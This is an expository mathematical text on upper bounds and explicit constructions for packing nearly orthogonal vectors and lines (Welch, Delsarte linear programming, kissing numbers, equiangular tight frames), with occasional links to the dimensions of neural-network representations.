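To prove the orthoplex bound, suppose that d + 2 vectors all had negative overlaps with one another. Any d + 1 of them are linearly dependent, so some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, equals zero. If the coefficients had both signs, we could move the negative terms to the other side to get two equal sums with positive coefficients. The inner product of these sums would be negative, because it would involve only overlaps between different vectors, but it would also be the squared length of a vector, which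 cannot be negative. So all the nonzero coefficients have the same sign, and we can take them to be positive. The inner product of this combination with the remaining vector is then negative, which is a contradiction because the combination is zero.

To apply these bounds to lines, we can replace each unit vector w with the d by d matrix wwᵀ − I/d, where I is the identity. A vector and its reverse give the same matrix, so each line becomes a single point. The matrices are symmetric and have trace zero, so they lie in a space of d(d + 1)/2 − 1 dimensions. Multiplying the matching entries of two such matrices and adding the products gives

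⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² − 1/d

This inner product is negative exactly when the two lines overlap by less than 1/√d in absolute value. The orthoplex bound allows at most d(d + 1)/2 of these matrices to have pairwise negative inner products. Any set of more than d(d + 1)/2 lines therefore has a coherence of at least 1/√d.

Applying the simplex bound to the same matrices gives the Welch bound again, which helps explain why Ivanitskiy and colleagues call it the Welch–Rankin bound.

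As the tolerance approaches 1/√d from below, the Welch bound's limit on the number of lines grows to infinity, but the orthoplex bound's limit stays finite. In 4,096 dimensions, where 1/√d is 1/64, the orthoplex bound allows at most 8,390,656 lines at any tolerance below 1/64. In 768 dimensions, it allows at most 295,296 lines at any tolerance below 1/√d.

### Higher powers of the overlap

For very large sets, the Welch and orthoplex bounds give almost the same lower limit on coherence, about 1/√d, whether the set has a billion vectors or 10³⁰. This is because both bounds come from squared overlaps, and when there are many pairs, a few large overlaps hardly affect the average of the squares. Higher even powers give large overlaps more weight. If one overlap is twice another, its square is 4 times as large, but its sixth power is 64 times as large.

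To use the power 2r, we can raise every entry of the Gram matrix to the power r. The new entries are themselves overlaps, but between longer vectors. For r = 2, the longer vector lists all products of two coordinates of the original one, for r = 3 all products of three, and so on. Since the order of the factors does not matter, these vectors lie in a space of dimension

D = d(d + 1)⋯(d + r − 1)/r!

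The diagonal entries are still 1, so the argument for total overlap works as before, with D in place of d. It gives Welch's bound of order r:

μ^(2r) ≥ (N/D − 1)/(N − 1)

Datta and colleagues prove the whole family this way. *A Criterion for Attaining the Welch Bounds* (2008) uses the same entrywise powers, and Tan traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Alon.

Datta and colleagues also point out that the bound of order r is useful only if N is greater than D. The higher orders therefore matter only for very large sets. At a width of 768, D is 295,296 for r = 2 and about 76 million for r = 3. At a width of 4,096, it is 8.4 million for r = 2 and 11.5 billion for r = 3.

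Welch's bounds also cover vectors with complex coordinates. For real vectors, the ones relevant to neural networks, a stronger version is available. The longer vectors cannot spread evenly over all D dimensions, because they always share a component. For r = 2, the products include the squares of the coordinates, which always add up to 1. The uniform distribution is again the best possible on average, so the average of the overlaps to the power 2r, with self-overlaps included, is at least

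1·3·5⋯(2r − 1) / (d(d + 2)⋯(d + 2r − 2))

For r = 1, this equals Welch's value of 1/D. In high dimensions, it is about 1.5 times Welch's value for r = 2 and 2.5 times Welch's value for r = 3.

Waldron (2020), in *A variational characterisation of projective spherical designs over the quaternions*, credits the real version to Sidelnikov, who published it in 1974, the same year as Welch's paper. According to Waldron, the sets that attain it are the finite sets over which every homogeneous polynomial of degree 2r has the same average as over the whole sphere. Such sets exist for every d and r if N is large enough.

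Tan rediscovered the version of the bound for real vectors and presented it as new before finding it in earlier work. His example explains a discrepancy in the paper by Datta and colleagues, who used a computer to search for seven vectors in the plane with the smallest sum of sixth powers of their inner products. The best sum they found was about 15.313, well above Welch's bound of 12.25. The real version gives a bound of 15.3125, so their set was essentially optimal.

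These bounds also limit N at tolerances above 1/√d. The fourth-power version does so up to about 1.32/√d, and the twelfth-power version does so past 2/√d. At ε = 2/√d, the twelfth-power version limits N to about d⁶/6,300, which is about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ in 4,096 dimensions. At any fixed multiple of 1/√d, a version with a high enough power limits N to a power of d. So N can't grow exponentially with d unless dε² also increases with d.

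Deregowska and Lewandowska recently proved an inequality that links consecutive even powers. For fourth powers of real overlaps, it says that

sum of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩⁴ ≥ (3/(d + 2)) × sum of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

where both sums include the self-overlaps. Applying such inequalities one after another only reproduces the bounds of Sidelnikov and Welch. But the new form keeps the actual sum of squares, which we can combine with other information. Away from the diagonal, each fourth power is at most μ² times the matching square, and the total-overlap bound limits the sum of squares from below. Together, these facts give

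μ² ≥ (3N − d(d + 2)) / ((d + 2)(N − d))

For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, the Welch bound requires a coherence of at least 0.0995. The fourth-power bound raises this to 0.118, and the combined inequality to 0.140. The angles in Sanderson's demonstration would therefore have needed a range at least as wide as 82 to 98 degrees.

At a fixed tolerance in high dimensions, even the strongest of Sidelnikov's bounds is far above the number of vectors that the covering argument guarantees. For 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, the strongest bound has order r = 57 and limits N to about 10¹¹⁴, while the covering argument guarantees about 7 billion.

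## Impossibility proofs: linear programming

The bounds of Welch and Sidelnikov each use a single even power of the overlap. A well-chosen combination of powers can give a much stronger bound, and in 1972 Philippe Delsarte, working on error-correcting codes, found a systematic way to look for the best one. Cohn and Zhao (2012), in *Sphere packing bounds via spherical codes*, credit the version for points on a sphere to Delsarte, Goethals and Seidel and, independently, to Kabatiansky and Levenshtein. In 4,096 dimensions, at a tolerance of 0.1, this version lowers the limit on N from about 10¹¹⁴ to about 10⁴⁴, which is still far above the number that the covering argument guarantees.

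### Gegenbauer polynomials

Delsarte's method on the sphere uses the Gegenbauer polynomials, one for each degree k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. In d dimensions, the first four are

P₀(t) = 1

P₁(t) = t

P₂(t) = (dt² − 1)/(d − 1)

P₃(t) = ((d + 2)t³ − 3t)/(d − 1)

Two conditions determine the whole list. Each polynomial equals 1 at t = 1, and any two of different degrees are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero when t is the overlap of two independent random unit vectors. Since P₀ is always 1, every other polynomial on the list averages to zero.

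The method depends on one property of these polynomials. For any unit vectors w₁, …, w_N in d dimensions and any degree k,

sum of P_k(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩) over all i and j ≥ 0

where the sum includes the terms with i = j. For k = 1, the sum is the squared length of w₁ + … + w_N, which cannot be negative. For k = 2, we can replace each vector w with the matrix wwᵀ − I/d, as in the proof of the orthoplex bound for lines. Two such matrices have inner product t² − 1/d, which is P₂(t) times the positive number 1 − 1/d. The sum for k = 2 is therefore also a squared length, up to a positive factor.

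For every degree k, there is likewise a map from unit vectors to longer vectors whose inner products are P_k of the original overlaps. *New upper bounds for average kissing numbers* (2026) credits this general result to Schoenberg, who used a formula of Gegenbauer's. As Cohn and Zhao explain, Schoenberg also proved a converse. Suppose that applying a continuous function to every entry of a Gram matrix never produces a matrix with a negative eigenvalue, whichever unit vectors in d dimensions we start from. Then the function is a sum of Gegenbauer polynomials with nonnegative coefficients, so the list contains every inequality of this kind.

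### Delsarte's bound

Take a polynomial f and write it as a combination of Gegenbauer polynomials:

f(t) = f₀P₀(t) + f₁P₁(t) + f₂P₂(t) + …

Suppose that f₀ is positive and no other coefficient is negative. Suppose also that f(t) is zero or negative at every overlap that two different vectors in the set are allowed to have. Then

N ≤ f(1)/f₀

The proof bounds the sum of f(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩) over all i and j from above and below. The N terms with i = j contribute Nf(1), and none of the other terms is positive, so the sum is at most Nf(1). When f is expanded by degree, the constant part contributes f₀N² and every other degree contributes at least zero, so the sum is at least f₀N². Hence f₀N² ≤ Nf(1), and dividing by f₀N gives the bound N ≤ f(1)/f₀.

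The coefficient f₀ is the average of f over the overlaps between random pairs of directions. A useful f therefore needs a positive average, with f(1) as small as possible, even though it can be positive only at overlaps beyond the tolerance ε. When ε is large compared with 1/√d, random pairs hardly ever overlap that much, so f has to be very large there and the bound is weak.

We can fix f₀ = 1, because multiplying f by a positive number does not change the ratio. We then minimize 1 + f₁ + f₂ + …, subject to one linear inequality for each allowed overlap. This is a linear program, hence the method's name. Any f that satisfies the conditions gives a valid bound, even if it does not minimize the sum.

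The allowed overlaps run from −1 to ε for a spherical code and from −ε to ε for lines. For lines, polynomials with only even powers of t are enough. *The kissing number in 48 dimensions for codes with certain forbidden distances* (2023) gives both versions.

The Welch bound is the simplest case for lines. Take f(t) = t² − ε², which is at most zero on the allowed range. The average of t² over random pairs is 1/d, so

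t² − ε² = (1/d − ε²) + (1 − 1/d)P₂(t)

Both coefficients are positive if dε² < 1. Dividing f(1) = 1 − ε² by f₀ = 1/d − ε² gives N ≤ d(1 − ε²)/(1 − dε²), which is the Welch bound solved for N. Three other short polynomials give classical or recent results.

| f(t) | Allowed overlaps | Limit on N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| t + a | −1 to −a | 1 + 1/a | Rankin's simplex bound |
| t² + t | −1 to 0 | 2d | Rankin's limit when no overlap is positive |
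| t² − ε² | −ε to ε | d(1 − ε²)/(1 − dε²) | Welch bound |
| t⁴ − ε²t² | −ε to ε | d(d + 2)(1 − ε²)/(3 − (d + 2)ε²) | Combined inequality of Deregowska and Lewandowska |

The last limit holds as long as its denominator is positive, which means up to a tolerance of about 1.7/√d.

### Kissing numbers in 8 and 24 dimensions

The method's best-known successes are two kissing numbers. A kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size in a given dimension. David Gregory and Isaac Newton discussed the three-dimensional case in 1694, as *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) recounts. Newton correctly thought the answer was 12, while Gregory suspected 13. Two balls that touch the central one do not overlap if their centres, seen from its middle, are at least 60 degrees apart. The cosine of 60 degrees is 1/2, so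 the kissing number corresponds to a tolerance of 1/2.

In eight dimensions, the E₈ lattice gives a code with 240 points, rescaled here to length 1. Of these, 112 have two nonzero coordinates, each ±1/√2. The other 128 have all eight coordinates equal to ±1/√8, with an even number of minus signs. The overlap between two different points is always −1, −1/2, 0 or 1/2.

To show that 241 points cannot fit, take

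f(t) = (t + 1)(t + 1/2)² t² (t − 1/2)

The squared factors are never negative, and (t + 1)(t − 1/2) is at most zero between −1 and 1/2, so f satisfies the condition on overlaps. Multiplied out, f is

t⁶ + (3/2)t⁵ + (1/4)t⁴ − (3/8)t³ − (1/8)t²

For random directions in eight dimensions, the odd powers average to zero, and t², t⁴ and t⁶ average to 1/8, 3/80 and 1/64. So f₀ is 1/64 + 3/320 − 1/64 = 3/320. Since f(1) is 9/4, the bound is (9/4) × (320/3) = 240. (The remaining coefficients also have to be nonnegative, and they are.)

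If a code meets the bound exactly, its overlaps guide the choice of f. The terms with i ≠ j must add up to zero, and since none of them is positive, each one must be zero. Every overlap in the code is therefore a root of f, as *Packing, coding, and ground states* (2016) notes for both of the famous cases. Roots inside the allowed range must be double roots, because otherwise f would change sign there and become positive.

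The other famous case is in 24 dimensions, where the shortest vectors of the Leech lattice give 196,560 points. Their overlaps are −1, −1/2, −1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/2. The polynomial with single roots at −1 and 1/2 and double roots at the other four values has degree 10 and gives a bound of exactly 196,560.

Levenshtein found both proofs in 1979, as did Odlyzko and Sloane independently. *Positive definite functions in distance geometry* (2009) describes them as surprisingly short and technically easier than any known proof in three dimensions. Bannai and Sloane later showed that both arrangements are unique, apart from rotations and reflections.

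The method rarely works this well. The kissing number is a whole number, so any upper bound below 241 would have settled the eight-dimensional problem, but the linear program gives exactly 240. According to *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*, the bound seems to be exact only in dimensions 1, 2, 8 and 24. In four dimensions, Odlyzko and Sloane got an upper bound of 25 from the linear program, one more than the true value of 24.

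Restricting the allowed overlaps makes it easier to find a suitable f. The best known arrangement in 48 dimensions has 52,416,000 points, and *The kissing number in 48 dimensions for codes with certain forbidden distances* proves that no arrangement avoiding certain overlaps has more. Without that restriction, the problem is still open.

The E₈ points also come in opposite pairs, so they give 120 lines in eight dimensions with a coherence of 1/2. Setting d = 8 and ε = 1/2 in the last row of the table gives a limit of exactly 120 lines. The Welch bound sets no limit here, because 1/2 is larger than 1/√8.

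### Levenshtein's polynomials

Levenshtein found a suitable polynomial for every dimension and tolerance. Each one gives the lowest bound of any valid polynomial of the same or lower degree, as Sardari and Zargar explain in *New upper bounds for spherical codes and packings* (2020). *A survey on the kissing numbers* (2015) credits the proof to Sidelnikov. Polynomials of higher degree can sometimes do better. Odlyzko and Sloane found stronger bounds than Levenshtein's for kissing numbers in dimensions 3 to 23, except 8.

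Levenshtein's bound has an especially simple form at certain tolerances. For a whole number r, let x_r be the largest root of the Gegenbauer polynomial of degree r, taken for d + 2 dimensions instead of d. If ε is at most x_r, a spherical code has at most

2 × d(d + 1)⋯(d + r − 1)/r!

points. The fraction is the number D from Welch's bound of order r. Since N lines give 2N points, at most D lines can fit at the same tolerance.

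The first three thresholds are 0, 1/√(d + 2) and √(3/(d + 4)), and the corresponding limits are 2d, d(d + 1) and d(d + 1)(d + 2)/3 points. In eight dimensions, the third threshold is 1/2 and the limit is 240. In 24 dimensions, the fifth threshold is 1/2 and the limit is 196,560.

When the tolerance ε is very close to zero, a more elementary argument can give a stronger bound than linear programming. If ε is positive but much smaller than 1/√d, the linear program allows about 2d + d²ε points, which is 3d at a tolerance of 1/d. Balla (2023), in *Small codes*, proved that the maximum stays close to 2d as long as ε is much smaller than d^(−2/3). His proof uses the same inequality between trace and rank as the total-overlap bound. Applying it requires a limit on the sum of squared overlaps, but some overlaps in a spherical code can be very negative. Balla limits their contribution by using the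 fact that a Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

The value d^(−2/3) is a real threshold. For infinitely many values of d, a construction of Sidelnikov's gives on the order of d^(4/3) points with overlaps of at most a constant times d^(−2/3), while the Welch bound allows only slightly more than d lines at such tolerances. At d = 4,096, d^(−2/3) is 1/256, and at most 4,369 lines can fit at that tolerance. The corresponding value of d^(4/3) is 65,536, though the construction fixes the number of points only up to a constant factor. At strict tolerances, a network that cuts off negative values could therefore have room for many more directions than one that keeps them.

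### The exponent at a fixed angle

To see how fast Levenshtein's bound grows, we need to know how large r has to be. When r is large but much smaller than d, the threshold x_r is close to 2√(r/d), so a tolerance of ε needs r to be about dε²/4. For such r, the number D is roughly (ed/r)^r, where e is 2.718…. Substituting r = dε²/4 and taking logarithms gives

ln N ≤ about (dε²/2)(1/2 + ln(2/ε))

This is the version for small ε. In 1978, Kabatiansky and Levenshtein proved a formula for every angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees. For spherical codes with minimum angle θ, as Sah, Sawhney and colleagues (2019), in *Exponential improvements for superball packing upper bounds*, state it, the limiting value of ln(N)/d as d grows is at most

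(1 + ρ) ln(1 + ρ) − ρ ln ρ, where ρ = (1 − sin θ)/(2 sin θ)

Here ρ is the limit of r/d. A tolerance of ε corresponds to sin θ = √(1 − ε²), so ρ is close to ε²/4 when ε is small.

The covering argument gives a lower limit for the same quantity, −ln(1 − ε²)/2, or about ε²/2. The table compares the two.

| Tolerance ε | Minimum angle | ln(N)/d from covering | ln(N)/d from Kabatiansky–Levenshtein | Ratio |
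|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.144 | 0.278 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | 0.0204 | 0.0575 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 0.00503 | 0.0176 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 87.1° | 0.00125 | 0.00524 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 89.4° | 0.0000500 | 0.000290 | 5.8 |

For small ε, the ratio is close to 1/2 + ln(2/ε), so it grows slowly but without limit as the tolerance ε shrinks. At ε = 0.1, the upper bound on N is roughly the lower bound raised to the power 3.5.

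The gap is much smaller if we fix N and compare the number of dimensions needed to hold N vectors. Both exponents are proportional to d, so the two answers differ by a factor of 3.5. If the covering argument guarantees that a set of vectors fits in a million dimensions at a tolerance of 0.1, the upper bound rules out fitting it in fewer than about 290,000.

These comparisons hold in the limit, as d grows and the angle stays fixed. For a particular d, the formula can be badly wrong. In 4,096 dimensions, with a tolerance of 1/64, the small-ε version gives an upper bound of 15 vectors, but the coordinate axes give 4,096 orthogonal ones. The tolerance here equals 1/√d, and the limiting result does not cover tolerances that shrink as d grows.

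Even at a tolerance of 0.1, 4,096 dimensions are too few for the formula to be accurate. It gives an unproven limit of about 2 × 10³¹ vectors, whereas Levenshtein's bound, which is proven, allows about 3 × 10⁴⁴ lines. The difference comes from approximating the threshold as 2√(r/d). By this approximation, r = 10 is nearly enough, since 2√(10/4,096) is 0.099, but the actual threshold for r = 10 is only 0.076, and the threshold first exceeds 0.1 at r = 16. Each extra step in r multiplies the bound by a few hundred.

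### Alon's rank bound

A bound of the same order follows from linear algebra alone. Alon (2009), in *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank*, considers an N by N matrix with ones on the diagonal and every other entry between −ε and ε. If the matrix has rank d, and ε is at least 1/√N and less than 1/2, then

d ≥ c · ln N/(ε² ln(1/ε))

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on N, d or ε. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) rearranges this into a limit on N, which is exponential in a constant times dε² ln(1/ε).

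The range for ε needs a lower end because the right-hand side grows without limit as ε approaches zero, but N perpendicular vectors, which have a coherence of zero, need only N dimensions. When ε is below 1/√N, the Welch bound gives the simpler result that d is more than N/2.

The proof extends this simpler result to larger tolerances by raising every entry of the matrix to a power. Take the matrix to be symmetric, and choose a whole number k for which ε^k is about 1/√N. This makes k about ln(N)/(2 ln(1/ε)). Raising every entry to the power k leaves the ones on the diagonal unchanged and shrinks all the other entries to at most ε^k in absolute value. The new matrix therefore has rank of at least about N/2. (Since k has to be a whole number, Alon first discards some of the rows and the matching columns to make ε^k small enough.)

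The power also increases the rank, but only to a limited extent. If the original matrix has rank d, the new one has rank at most D, the number of products of k coordinates, and D is at most (e(k + d)/k)^k. This bound must be at least about N/2, where N is about (1/ε²)^k. Taking k-th roots shows that e(k + d)/k is at least about 1/ε². When ε is small, d must then be at least about k/(eε²), and substituting the value of k gives the theorem.

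This is essentially the argument behind Welch's higher-order bounds. For small ε, it limits ln N to about 5.4 dε² ln(1/ε). This is much weaker than the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound, whose exponent has a leading term about eleven times smaller, but the theorem holds for every d and N in its range, and ε may shrink as d grows.

The theorem also covers matrices that are not symmetric, because Alon can replace such a matrix with the average of itself and its transpose, which is symmetric and has at most twice the rank. The theorem therefore applies even if a network stores features along one set of directions and reads them along another.

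Without the factor ln(1/ε), the upper bound would fail for some values of ε. In some dimensions d, about d²/2 vectors fit with a coherence near 1/√d. At that coherence, dε² is close to 1, so a bound exponential in a constant times dε² would not grow with d. At a fixed ε, however, no known existence proof gives enough vectors to match the bound with the logarithm included.

Alon used the theorem to show that the dimension in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which is of order ln(N)/δ² for N points and a distortion of δ, is close to the smallest possible. He proved that even the corners of a regular simplex, which are all the same distance apart, need at least a constant times ln(N)/(δ² ln(1/δ)) dimensions.

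### Later improvements

No one has improved the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein exponent since 1978. Later work has lowered the bound only by constant factors, and only for angles below about 63 degrees or for the related problem of packing balls in flat space.

The angle of 63 degrees comes from Kabatiansky and Levenshtein's comparison of spherical codes with different minimum angles. A cap placed at random on the sphere contains, on average, the same share of a code's points as of the sphere's area. If the code has minimum angle θ, a suitable projection spreads the points in the cap into a code with a larger minimum angle θ′, so a limit on the number of points for θ′ also gives one for θ. For any θ below 62.997 degrees, the best choice of θ′ is 62.997 degrees, and the resulting limit is exponentially better than the one from applying Levenshtein's polynomials directly to θ. For larger θ, the direct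 method gives a better limit.

Cohn and Zhao improved a similar comparison, between spherical codes and packings of balls. The original version lifted the centres of the balls onto a sphere in one extra dimension. Cohn and Zhao instead projected the centres outward onto a sphere in the same dimension, which lowered the bound on packing density by a factor of about 1.26 on average. Sardari and Zargar then built the comparison for codes into a single function f for Delsarte's method, which does not require f to be a polynomial. In sufficiently high dimensions, this reduced the bound to at most 0.4325 times its previous value at every angle below 63 degrees.

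*Stiefel manifolds and upper bounds for spherical codes and packings* (Zargar, 2024) improved this factor to 1/e, about 0.368, and showed that no function in the family it considers can do better. For spherical codes, the new bound is, on geometric average, 0.2304 times the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound. This combines the factor 1/e with a factor of about 0.63, which comes from comparing the code with one in a space two dimensions smaller than in the original argument.

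A factor of 0.23 lowers ln N by about 1.5. For the kissing problem, where the upper bound on ln N grows by 0.278 per dimension, this is like removing five dimensions. An angle of 63 degrees corresponds to an overlap of 0.454, so none of these improvements affects tolerances such as 0.1. *The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* (2025) also mentions only constant-factor gains over Kabatiansky and Levenshtein.

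Linear programming can probably still give somewhat better bounds, but for ball packings it cannot close the gap between the upper bound and the densest known packings. In d dimensions, those packings fill about 2^(−d) of space, up to subexponential factors, while the best upper bound is about 2^(−0.599d). Zargar cites numerical work suggesting that linear programming could improve the exponent from 0.599 to 0.604, and a proof by Torquato and Stillinger that current linear programs cannot get past 0.779. Semidefinite programming is more powerful but practical only in low dimensions. According to Zargar, some mathematicians expect the true density to be close to that of the known packings, but proving this seems too difficult for now.

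## Explicit constructions: equiangular lines, tight frames and Kerdock sets

In 4,096 dimensions, mathematicians can construct about 8.4 million lines with a coherence of exactly 1/64, which the upper bounds prove is the lowest possible for a set of that size. Sets like this come from algebra and combinatorics, and a short formula gives each vector. The oldest examples are sets of lines that all meet at the same angle.

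### Equiangular lines and Gerzon's limit

Lines through the origin are equiangular if every pair meets at the same angle. If we choose a unit vector along each line, the overlap of any two is α or −α for a single number α. *Equiangular lines with a fixed angle* (Jiang, Tidor and colleagues, 2019) credits van Lint and Seidel with first formally asking how many such lines fit in d dimensions.

Gerzon proved that there are at most d(d + 1)/2 equiangular lines in d dimensions. The proof replaces each unit vector w with the d by d matrix wwᵀ, much as in the orthoplex bound for lines. The inner product of two such matrices is the squared overlap of their vectors, which is 1 when the matrices are the same and α² when they come from different lines.

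Suppose that some combination of the matrices, with coefficients c₁, …, c_N, equals zero. Let s be the sum of the coefficients. Taking the inner product of the combination with the j-th matrix gives

(1 − α²)cⱼ + α²s = 0

This equation is the same for every j, so all the coefficients equal a single number c, and s is Nc. The equation then becomes (1 − α² + Nα²)c = 0. The bracket is positive, so c is zero, and the N matrices are therefore linearly independent. They lie in the space of symmetric d by d matrices, which has dimension d(d + 1)/2, so N is at most d(d + 1)/2.

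A set that reaches the limit of N = d(d + 1)/2 must also be a tight frame. Its matrices wwᵀ span the symmetric matrices, so some combination of them equals the identity. Each wwᵀ has inner product 1 with the identity, and the same calculation then shows that all the coefficients are equal. The set is therefore an equiangular tight frame (ETF), and its coherence equals the Welch bound, which is 1/√(d + 2) for this N.

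Three lines at 60 degrees reach the limit in the plane. Mathematicians know of only three larger cases.

| Dimension d | Lines N | (N − d)/(d(N − 1)) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3/15 | 1/√5 |
| 7 | 28 | 21/189 | 1/3 |
| 23 | 276 | 253/6,325 | 1/5 |

The six lines are the diagonals of an icosahedron. The 28 lines are spanned by the vectors in eight dimensions that have two coordinates equal to 3 and six equal to −1. The coordinates of each vector add up to zero, so the vectors lie in a seven-dimensional subspace. Each has squared length 24. The inner product of two different vectors is 8 if they have a 3 in the same position and −8 otherwise, so every overlap is 1/3 or −1/3.

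The 276 lines come from the Leech lattice, which also gives the best kissing arrangement in 24 dimensions. If v is a lattice vector whose squared length is 3/2 times that of the shortest nonzero vectors, there are 276 ways to write v as a sum of two of those shortest vectors, x and y. In each case x − y is perpendicular to v, and these differences give 276 lines in the remaining 23 dimensions.

For some time, it was unclear whether the number of equiangular lines in d dimensions could grow like d². De Caen showed that it can by constructing 2(d + 1)²/9 lines for every d of the form 6·4ⁱ − 1. In 1,535 dimensions, this gives 524,288 lines.

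### When real ETFs exist

De Caen's sets are not tight frames, and their coherence is somewhat above the Welch bound. Sets that reach the bound exactly are rare. To see why, take the Gram matrix of an ETF, remove the ones on the diagonal and divide by the coherence μ. This leaves a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and 1 or −1 everywhere else. Since the Gram matrix of a tight frame has only the eigenvalues N/d and 0, the new matrix also has just two eigenvalues:

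−1/μ and (N − d)/(dμ)

The matrix has whole-number entries, so any irrational eigenvalue must be paired with another of the same multiplicity. The two eigenvalues here have multiplicities N − d and d, so both must be whole numbers unless N = 2d. If N is also at least d + 2, then by a further argument, they must be odd. The coherence of such an ETF can therefore only be 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on.

These conditions eliminate almost every pair of d and N. *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (Fickus and Mixon, 2015) lists the pairs that satisfy them with N greater than 2d and at most 1,300. Gerzon's limit alone would allow about 379,000 pairs in this range, but only 79 satisfy the conditions. The June 2016 version gives constructions for 32 of the 79 and rules out three, leaving 44 open.

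A larger dimension does not necessarily allow a larger ETF. No ETF in 4,096 dimensions has more than 4,097 vectors. A larger one would need either N = 2d, which requires d to be odd, or 1/μ equal to an odd number m for which m² − 4,096 divides 4,095, and no such m exists. A similar calculation gives a maximum of 769 vectors in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

For the same reason, few dimensions can reach Gerzon's limit. Above three dimensions, d + 2 must be the square of an odd number, which leaves 7, 23, 47, 79, 119 and so on. Makhnev ruled out 47, and Bannai, Munemasa and Venkov found a different proof that rules out both 47 and 79.

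The surviving cases correspond to strongly regular graphs, in which every point has the same number of neighbours and the number of neighbours that two points share depends only on whether the two are joined. To build the graph from an ETF, we reverse some of the vectors so that they all have a positive overlap with the last one, then drop the last one. Each remaining vector becomes a point, and two points are joined if their vectors have a negative overlap. The six lines of the icosahedron give a pentagon. Conversely, any strongly regular graph with the right parameters gives an ETF, so real ETFs can be found by searching for these graphs.

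Some ETFs have a simple direct construction. We can start with four points and assign a dimension to each of the six pairs. Each point belongs to three pairs, so we place the four diagonals of a cube in those three dimensions, where they overlap by 1/3. This gives 16 vectors in six dimensions. Vectors from different points share only one dimension, where each has a coordinate of ±1/√3, so they also overlap by 1/3. The same method works for larger systems of points and blocks known as Steiner systems.

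Every ETF of N vectors in d dimensions has a partner ETF of N vectors in N − d dimensions. For example, the partner of the 28 lines in seven dimensions is a set of 28 lines in 21 dimensions, with an overlap of 1/9. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that ETFs have appeared as the final weights of some neural networks after very long training.

With complex coordinates, the limit on equiangular lines rises from d(d + 1)/2 to d², and Zauner's conjecture is that sets of d² such lines exist in every dimension. By mid-2016, there were exact solutions for all dimensions up to 17 and a few larger ones, and numerical solutions up to 67. Farokhi and Xiao (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Principle for Optimal Quantum Encoding*, count these sets among the best ways to encode data in a small quantum system. The residual stream of a language model has real coordinates, so the d(d + 1)/2 limit applies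 to it.

### Linear growth at a fixed angle

The angles of the large equiangular sets all approach 90 degrees as d grows. If the angle stays fixed, the number of lines grows only in proportion to d.

Jiang and colleagues found the exact number for every fixed angle in sufficiently high dimensions. Their answer depends on graphs. The spectral radius of a graph is the largest eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every pair of joined points and a 0 elsewhere. For a common overlap α, let λ = (1 − α)/(2α), and let v be the smallest number of points in any graph whose spectral radius is exactly λ. If such a graph exists, the maximum number of lines is

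v(d − 1)/(v − 1), rounded down

If no such graph exists, the maximum is d plus a number that becomes negligible compared with d.

| Overlap α | λ | Smallest graph | Maximum for large d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | two joined points | 2(d − 1) |
| 1/(1 + 2√2) ≈ 0.26 | √2 | path of three points | 3(d − 1)/2 |
| 1/5 | 2 | triangle | 3(d − 1)/2 |
| 1/7 | 3 | four points, all joined | 4(d − 1)/3 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | none | between d and d + 2 |

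A simple set attains the value for α = 1/3. It has a pair of vectors for each of the d − 1 axes other than the first. Both vectors in a pair have coordinate 1/√3 on the first axis, and on the pair's own axis their coordinates are √(2/3) and −√(2/3). All their other coordinates are zero. The two vectors in a pair overlap by 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and vectors from different pairs overlap by 1/3.

To prove that no set is larger, draw a graph with a point for each vector and join two points if their overlap is −α. Write A for its adjacency matrix, I for the identity and J for the matrix of all ones. The Gram matrix then equals

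2α(λI − A + J/2)

The Gram matrix has rank at most d and J has rank 1, so λI − A has rank at most d + 1. Therefore N is at most d + 1 plus the multiplicity of λ as an eigenvalue of A.

If λ is the largest eigenvalue of A, it occurs at most once in each connected piece of the graph. Every piece in which it occurs has at least v points, which leads to the formula. The harder case is when λ is the second-largest eigenvalue. *Equiangular Lines and Spherical Codes in Euclidean Space* (Balla, Dräxler and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to reverse some of the vectors so that each one has a negative overlap with only a bounded number of others. Jiang and colleagues then proved that in a connected graph of this kind, the second eigenvalue occurs at most C·N/ln ln N times for some constant C, which is negligible compared with N.

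Their proof applies only when d is larger than a doubly exponential function of λ and v, so it does not cover most angles at d = 4,096. For α = 1/3, however, Lemmens and Seidel showed in 1973 that the maximum number of lines is 2(d − 1) for every d ≥ 15. At most 8,190 lines in 4,096 dimensions can therefore overlap by exactly 1/3, whereas the covering argument guarantees more than 10⁹⁸ lines that overlap by at most 1/3.

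Balla and colleagues proved that if every angle between the lines comes from a fixed list of r angles, the number of lines is at most a constant times d^r, which is polynomial in d. For a set to grow exponentially with d, the number of different angles must therefore increase with d too.

### Packing lines without a common angle

Since most pairs of d and N have no ETF, the general problem is to find N lines with the lowest possible coherence, where the overlaps need not be equal. Conway, Hardin and Sloane (1996) studied this problem for lines, planes and higher-dimensional subspaces in *Packing Lines, Planes, etc*. It is known as Grassmannian packing because the set of all subspaces of a given dimension is called a Grassmannian. Their interest began in 1992, when the oncologist Julian Rosenman asked how to separate laser beams passing through a tumour as widely as possible.

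Optimal sets of lines need not reach the Welch bound. For five lines in three dimensions, the bound is 0.41, but Fejes Tóth proved in 1965 that five lines cannot have a lower coherence than the best set of six. Removing one of the icosahedron's six diagonals therefore leaves an optimal set of five, with a coherence of 0.45.

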